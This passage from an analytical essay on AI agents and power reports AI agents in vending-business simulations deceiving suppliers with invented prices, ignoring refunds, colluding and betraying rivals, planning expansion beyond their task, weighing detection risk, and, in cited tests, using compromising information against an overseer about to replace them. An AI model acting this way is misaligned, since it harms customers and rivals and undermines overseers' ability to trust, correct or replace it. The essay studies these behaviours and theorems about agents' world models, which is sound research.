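These lies fit a prediction that the supplier will offer a lower price to a buyer who seems to have a better alternative, and in the soda example that prediction would have been correct. But a simple habit of quoting a price about a fifth below the real one would produce much the same emails. A real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice, which would make the habit less useful.

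Customers who wanted their money back had less influence over some of the agents than suppliers did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 refunded a total of $8.54 in six competitive games. In one of them, it reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty. It may have correctly judged how these customers would respond, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won.

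### Rivals at the same location

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. An agent therefore has to deal with rivals that can see its prices and respond.

The business magazine Inc. Russia describes a game among GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle. Once the others had agreed, Sol charged $2.14 and undercut them. Opus's water sales dropped to zero overnight, and the next day Opus charged $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

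Sol may have predicted that its rivals would keep to the agreement long enough for a small price cut to be profitable. It may have failed to predict how soon Opus would match the cut, or it may have thought that one good day was worth losing the agreement. The complaint was an attempt to use management's power against a rival, but it had no effect because, as TechRepublic explains, management answered every report with the same automatic message and never intervened.

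Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. It also broke 11 agreements with rivals, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part. The three newest models played four later games without colluding. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930.

Some agents also exploited rivals' stock shortages. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sold candy bars at a high markup to competitors that urgently needed them. It also reports that the model directed competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the reasoning of another Claude model, which planned to become a competitor's wholesaler so that it could dictate his prices. The model saw a chance of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I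 control the supply chain".

This plan resembles that of the firm that pays to weaken its counterpart's outside option before they divide $100. To make it, the model had to connect three facts about the rival that a single measure of demand doesn't contain: the rival needed stock, had no other source and was free to set its retail prices.

Fable 5 used such tactics more than its competitors did, but it finished behind Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten.

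Opus 4.8 could describe a rival's weakness quite precisely and still do badly. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the agent threatened a rival with a price war, arguing that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival would run out of money first. Yet it charged more for Coke than nearby machines did and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped. It also sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". The agent evidently either didn't understand its leverage over customers and suppliers as well as its leverage over rivals, or didn't use that understanding.

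Andon Labs suspects that memory was part of the problem. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as at the next setting down, so it had to compress its records more often, and it earned less. A bad decision may therefore come from losing a fact about a supplier, even if the model could have predicted the supplier's behavior from complete records.

### What the transcripts can show

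In the pricing experiments with tables, researchers could read every number that determined a program's choice. A language model's transcript contains its written reasoning, notes and emails, but a very large calculation inside the model determines its next word. The written reasoning may omit factors that affected the model's choice or include some that had no effect.

Opus 5.5's invented price history is an example. In the passage Andon Labs quotes, the model reasons about setting "counter prices" somewhat below a benchmark. The claim that an earlier distributor had charged these prices appears only in the email. Anyone who read only the quoted passage would see a buyer preparing an offer and miss the deception.

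An agent's stated principles don't always predict its behavior. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered making a price agreement with a rival under the name "market stabilization", which would give it "plausible deniability".

The transcripts show that these models can describe leverage in detail when the description would be useful. A Q-learning table can't do this, and the managers who didn't mention their rivals' reactions didn't do it either. To test whether the descriptions affect what the agent does, researchers could insert only a prediction, as in the cleaner test for pricing agents. For example, an agent that invents competing quotes because it expects them to work should do so less often if a note says that the supplier never considers them.

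The agent's instructions are another possible cause. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the agent was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance. An agent might read this as permission to lie, which would explain why it lied but not how it knew which lie would help. TechRepublic also mentions a separate benchmark in which clearly instructing the tested models not to coerce others reduced their worst behavior.

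The models often realized that the business wasn't real. Manthorpe says that Opus 4.6 worked this out. Opus 4.8 wrote that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices, and Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customers were simulated. We can't tell from these remarks how the models would have acted if the idea of a simulation hadn't occurred to them. A controlled test would give the same model the same shop twice, described once as real and once as simulated, and compare its conduct. Andon Labs relied instead on what the models wrote during their runs.

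If an agent knows it is in a simulation, that weakens the evidence about its motives more than the evidence about its knowledge. A person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work, but he still has to know how bluffing works. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard the results more as individual observations than as a firm basis for comparing models. It also reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss them. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do.

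### Power beyond the shop

Most of what these agents wrote about leverage concerned a particular supplier's price or a particular rival's next move, which is what a local response model covers. A few episodes went beyond this. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 started a wholesale business, offered rivals discounts only if they kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although its task was to run one.

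The second machine would have given the agent a resource that the task didn't offer, which is one sign of a general model of power. But business manuals recommend expanding, and the plan doesn't show that the agent predicted how anyone would respond if it took more than it was permitted. The wholesale scheme did involve predicting responses, but only those of competitors in the same market.

The agents' remarks about punishment come closer to a model of their overseers. Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it and decided that the rules allowed price coordination. On another occasion, it turned down an agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules". If these reasons had any effect, the agent was choosing its moves based partly on how someone with power over it would react. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance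 fraud, even when the researchers encouraged it. Andon Labs similarly speculates that this model's limits may depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm it would do.

The model could also show that pattern without estimating its risk of getting caught. If trainers notice fraud more easily than subtle collusion, they will correct it more often, and the model will learn to avoid fraud without representing the trainers. A case where fraud is impossible to detect would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that estimates the risk might commit fraud, while one that has simply learned to avoid it would still refuse.

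Competence at the task doesn't seem to depend on these broader ideas. Andon Labs says the most successful models tend to keep using their tools steadily all year and to buy stock cheaply, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Bargaining requires some idea of what will persuade a supplier, but an agent can find a cheaper supplier just by comparing prices.

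## From knowing how counterparts respond to a general model of power

A shop agent can keep its costs down just by comparing prices, without predicting how any supplier will react. Cases like this cast doubt on the idea that an agent that chooses well must have an internal model of others' reactions. Even an agent with such a model may still know nothing about power in general. Researchers have tried to settle with a proof whether good behavior implies an internal model.

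### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If the title were right, a seller that kept its profits steady would have to be a model of its customers and rivals.

Conant and Ashby's paper proves much less than that. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows that under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule that always gives the same action in the same situation. Conant and Ashby count this rule as the model. But the rule may give the same action in *every* situation, so a bakery that never changes its price could count as having a model of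 its rival. Wentworth's blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics.

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add that the proof covers only good regulators that are no more complex than they need to be. They prove a replacement that covers every good regulator. Whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within a set of good states, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as it senses new things. However, the observer chooses this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain simple artificial agents that do their tasks without any apparent model. Their theorem therefore can't be used to tell a baker who understands her rival from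 one who has inherited a good rule.

### How an agent's choices can reveal a world model

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that can achieve many different goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. At each step, the agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on that state and action. These *transition probabilities* never change. A *world model* here is an approximation of them.

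The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, in the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in a fixed order, and either-or goals let the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

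The theorem allows the agent to make mistakes, but for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

The proof recovers a transition probability with a series of either-or goals. Suppose an agent runs the bakery from the first section, and the rival matches 80% of the agent's price cuts. An outsider who doesn't know this number offers the agent two ways to succeed. Either the rival must match at most *r* of the agent's next ten cuts, or it must match more than *r*. After each cut, the agent gets both prices back to $4 before cutting again. The two alternatives begin with different actions, so the agent's first move shows which it has chosen.

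The rival has a 68% chance of matching more than seven of ten cuts, but only a 38% chance of matching more than eight. A perfectly competent agent will therefore choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 7 and switch to "at most *r*" when *r* is 8. It would switch there only if the chance of the rival matching any one cut were between about 74% and 84%, so the outsider learns roughly how the rival responds without watching the rival. With 100 cuts instead of ten, the range would narrow to about one percentage point.

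A less competent agent might switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 80% and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 6 percentage points when goals have 101 subgoals and 2 points when they have 1,001. Long goals can make up for frequent failure. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent still gives an estimate within 8 points when goals have 101 subgoals.

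The proof depends only on the agent's behavior, so it holds for any training method. Even an agent that learned by model-free methods must contain a world model if it can achieve enough of these goals.

The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. To maximize the chance that the rival cuts its price tomorrow, an agent only has to know which of its own prices makes a cut more likely. In Dahl's terms, it needs to know whether its power is positive or negative, but not how large it is. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

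They also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### When the environment includes other people

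Richens and colleagues write about a single agent, but their definition doesn't restrict what causes the environment to change. In the bakery's case, the rival causes some of the changes. The recovered model therefore includes the rival's response function, and anyone who has the model can calculate the agent's leverage. For agents that meet the theorem's conditions, making good choices implies having information about how others react.

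A pricing program with a single goal doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, which require competence at many tasks. Q-learning programs can earn high profits, but nobody can ask them to pursue a different goal, such as getting a rival to match exactly seven price cuts. The inference, however, is supposed to hold for any system that is competent at one task.

The agent doesn't have to be able to do everything, though. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, recovers a model from choices between just two sequences. Suppose the agent can try to get the rival to match seven cuts in a row, which succeeds 21% of the time, or to ignore one cut, which succeeds 20% of the time. It should choose the seven matches, but if it needs eight, the chance drops to 17% and it should switch. These two choices alone show that the probability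 of a match is between 79.7% and 81.2%. Cifuentes also proves a version for agents that choose partly at random, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. A general-purpose assistant that carries out many kinds of instructions comes much closer to these conditions than a pricing program does.

People also learn, whereas the theorem assumes that transition probabilities stay the same. A rival that has matched ten price cuts may decide that it can't afford to match the eleventh. The state could include whatever the rival remembers. Tit-for-tat, for example, is stable once the state includes the player's last move. But an agent can't see everything that affects a person's reaction, such as how much the person trusts it. The theorem also requires that the agent can return to any earlier state, and some changes, such as a rival's bankruptcy, are permanent.

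Cifuentes shows that the result can still hold when the agent only partly observes the state, depending on how we define the goals. In his proof, the goals refer to the true state, so an agent might have to win a supplier's trust even if it can't tell whether it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the result can fail. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals as well as possible without knowing anything about its environment. An election campaign has a milder version of this problem because it never sees how any individual votes.

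The agent in the proof also has unlimited time, so even one that moves at random will eventually reach every state and can do as well as one that plans its route. Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if delay hurt the agent, as it hurts a campaign before Election Day.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that must learn from experience which of several environments it is in. Suppose a seller deals with two buyers who have just made the same offer. One will walk away if the seller holds firm, and the other will give in. If the seller does nearly as well as possible with both, its memory must differ between them when it replies, unless a single reply works well enough with both.

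The researchers tested the idea in a small simulated maze where a corridor leads to a fork. In some runs, the controls for up and down were swapped, and the agent could discover this only by trying them. All the agents used Q-learning with neural networks. The agent without memory reached the correct end in 19% of tests, while those with memory did so in 75% to 88%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When agents with memory came back to the fork after trying one branch, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time. For the agent without memory, it did no better than chance.

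Remembering which of two buyers one faces takes far less information than storing a response function. To recover the transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the memory can also predict how well each action would serve an extra set of test goals. The hidden difference between buyers also stays fixed throughout each run, so the result doesn't cover a buyer who secretly becomes more stubborn during the talks because of how the seller treats him.

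Even where the original theorem applies, the agent may not use the model when it plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy contains the information. The same was true of the Q-learning table, from which an outsider could sometimes reconstruct a rival's strategy. A general agent is more flexible than the table because it can pursue many goals against the same rival, but the theorem doesn't imply that it could adjust if the rival changed. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An earlier theorem by two of them shows that agents that can adapt to a wide range of changes must have learned a causal model. A baker who drops her planned price cut when she hears about the rival's new owner is closer to this kind of agent.

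### AlphaGo and the edge of the board

An agent can plan with an excellent model of its opponent's responses without having a general model of power. AlphaGo, which beat the strongest human players of Go, chooses its moves by looking ahead at the opponent's possible replies. If it threatens a large group of stones, it can predict that the opponent will probably defend them. By Dahl's measure, it has a great deal of power over the opponent's next move.

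Carlsmith accepts that AlphaGo plans with a model of its world, but he denies that it has strategic awareness, because that model covers only the Go board and not the people who organized the match or the computer the program runs on. AlphaGo is therefore a counterexample to the last step of the inference. It was better than any human at a task that depends on another player's reactions, and it didn't need a general model of power.

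But business, unlike Go, has no rules that list everything an opponent can do. A supplier who feels cheated can hire a lawyer or complain to the agent's owner, who can switch the agent off. An agent that does well in business for years might have to foresee such reactions. The world-model theorem gives this reply some support, because the recovered model covers whatever the agent's goals depend on, and in business that could include how the owner responds to complaints.

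However, the theorem allows an agent to know little about rare events. Suppose a certain kind of complaint leads the owner to suspend the agent 1% of the time. With a δ of 0.1 and goals of 101 subgoals, the formula allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the agent might make the same choices if it treated the risk as zero. Richens and colleagues confirm that an imperfect agent doesn't have to learn every improbable transition. Many of the reactions that matter most to an agent's power, such as investigations, lawsuits and shutdowns, are rare in ordinary business. The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown at all, because the agent can't return from it.

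### What language models know about their overseers

Language models may learn about power from their training text rather than from the tasks people give them. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that this text contains many descriptions of actions, interactions and their consequences. Learning to predict the next word can also teach a model what tends to follow an action. The text covers price wars, strikes and court cases as well as AI companies, safety tests and off switches. A model that learns how a supplier reacts to a bluff may also learn how a company reacts when its software misbehaves.

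Skill at predicting counterparts could also carry over to overseers. Like a counterpart, a supervisor who reviews an agent's work reacts to what the agent does, has beliefs the agent can influence, and has an outside option, which is to replace the agent. In the hold-up experiment, language models worked out from the rules alone what a buyer would offer. A model given a similar description of a supervisor's incentives could plausibly predict how the supervisor would respond. Carlsmith adds that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to the people who provided it.

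But if language models learn about power mainly from text, one that is bad at selling may have learned as much about power as one that is good at it. A pricing program trained only on prices and profits would have learned nothing about power, however profitable it was.

Strategic awareness also requires a system to use this knowledge in its plans, and models sometimes fail to use much simpler knowledge. The shop agent Claudius, for example, agreed that its discounts made little sense but soon went back to offering them. Since models can ignore what they know about a customer, we can't assume they will act on what they have read about off switches. But in the hold-up study, the two strongest models used the rules much better than the smaller ones did, so these failures may become less common as models improve.

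Anthropic reported in 2025 that models in contrived tests sometimes used compromising information against the person who was about to replace them. Models can therefore take leverage over an overseer into account when they plan. The tests don't show that the models learned this by dealing with customers or competitors, or that doing such work well requires it.

A more direct test would start with identical copies of one language model. Researchers could train some copies to negotiate and others to do something unrelated, such as translating manuals, then give them all tasks in which success depends on an overseer's reactions. If the negotiators predicted those reactions better and changed their plans accordingly, learning about counterparts would have improved their model of overseers. If both groups did equally well, whatever they knew about overseers probably came from earlier training.
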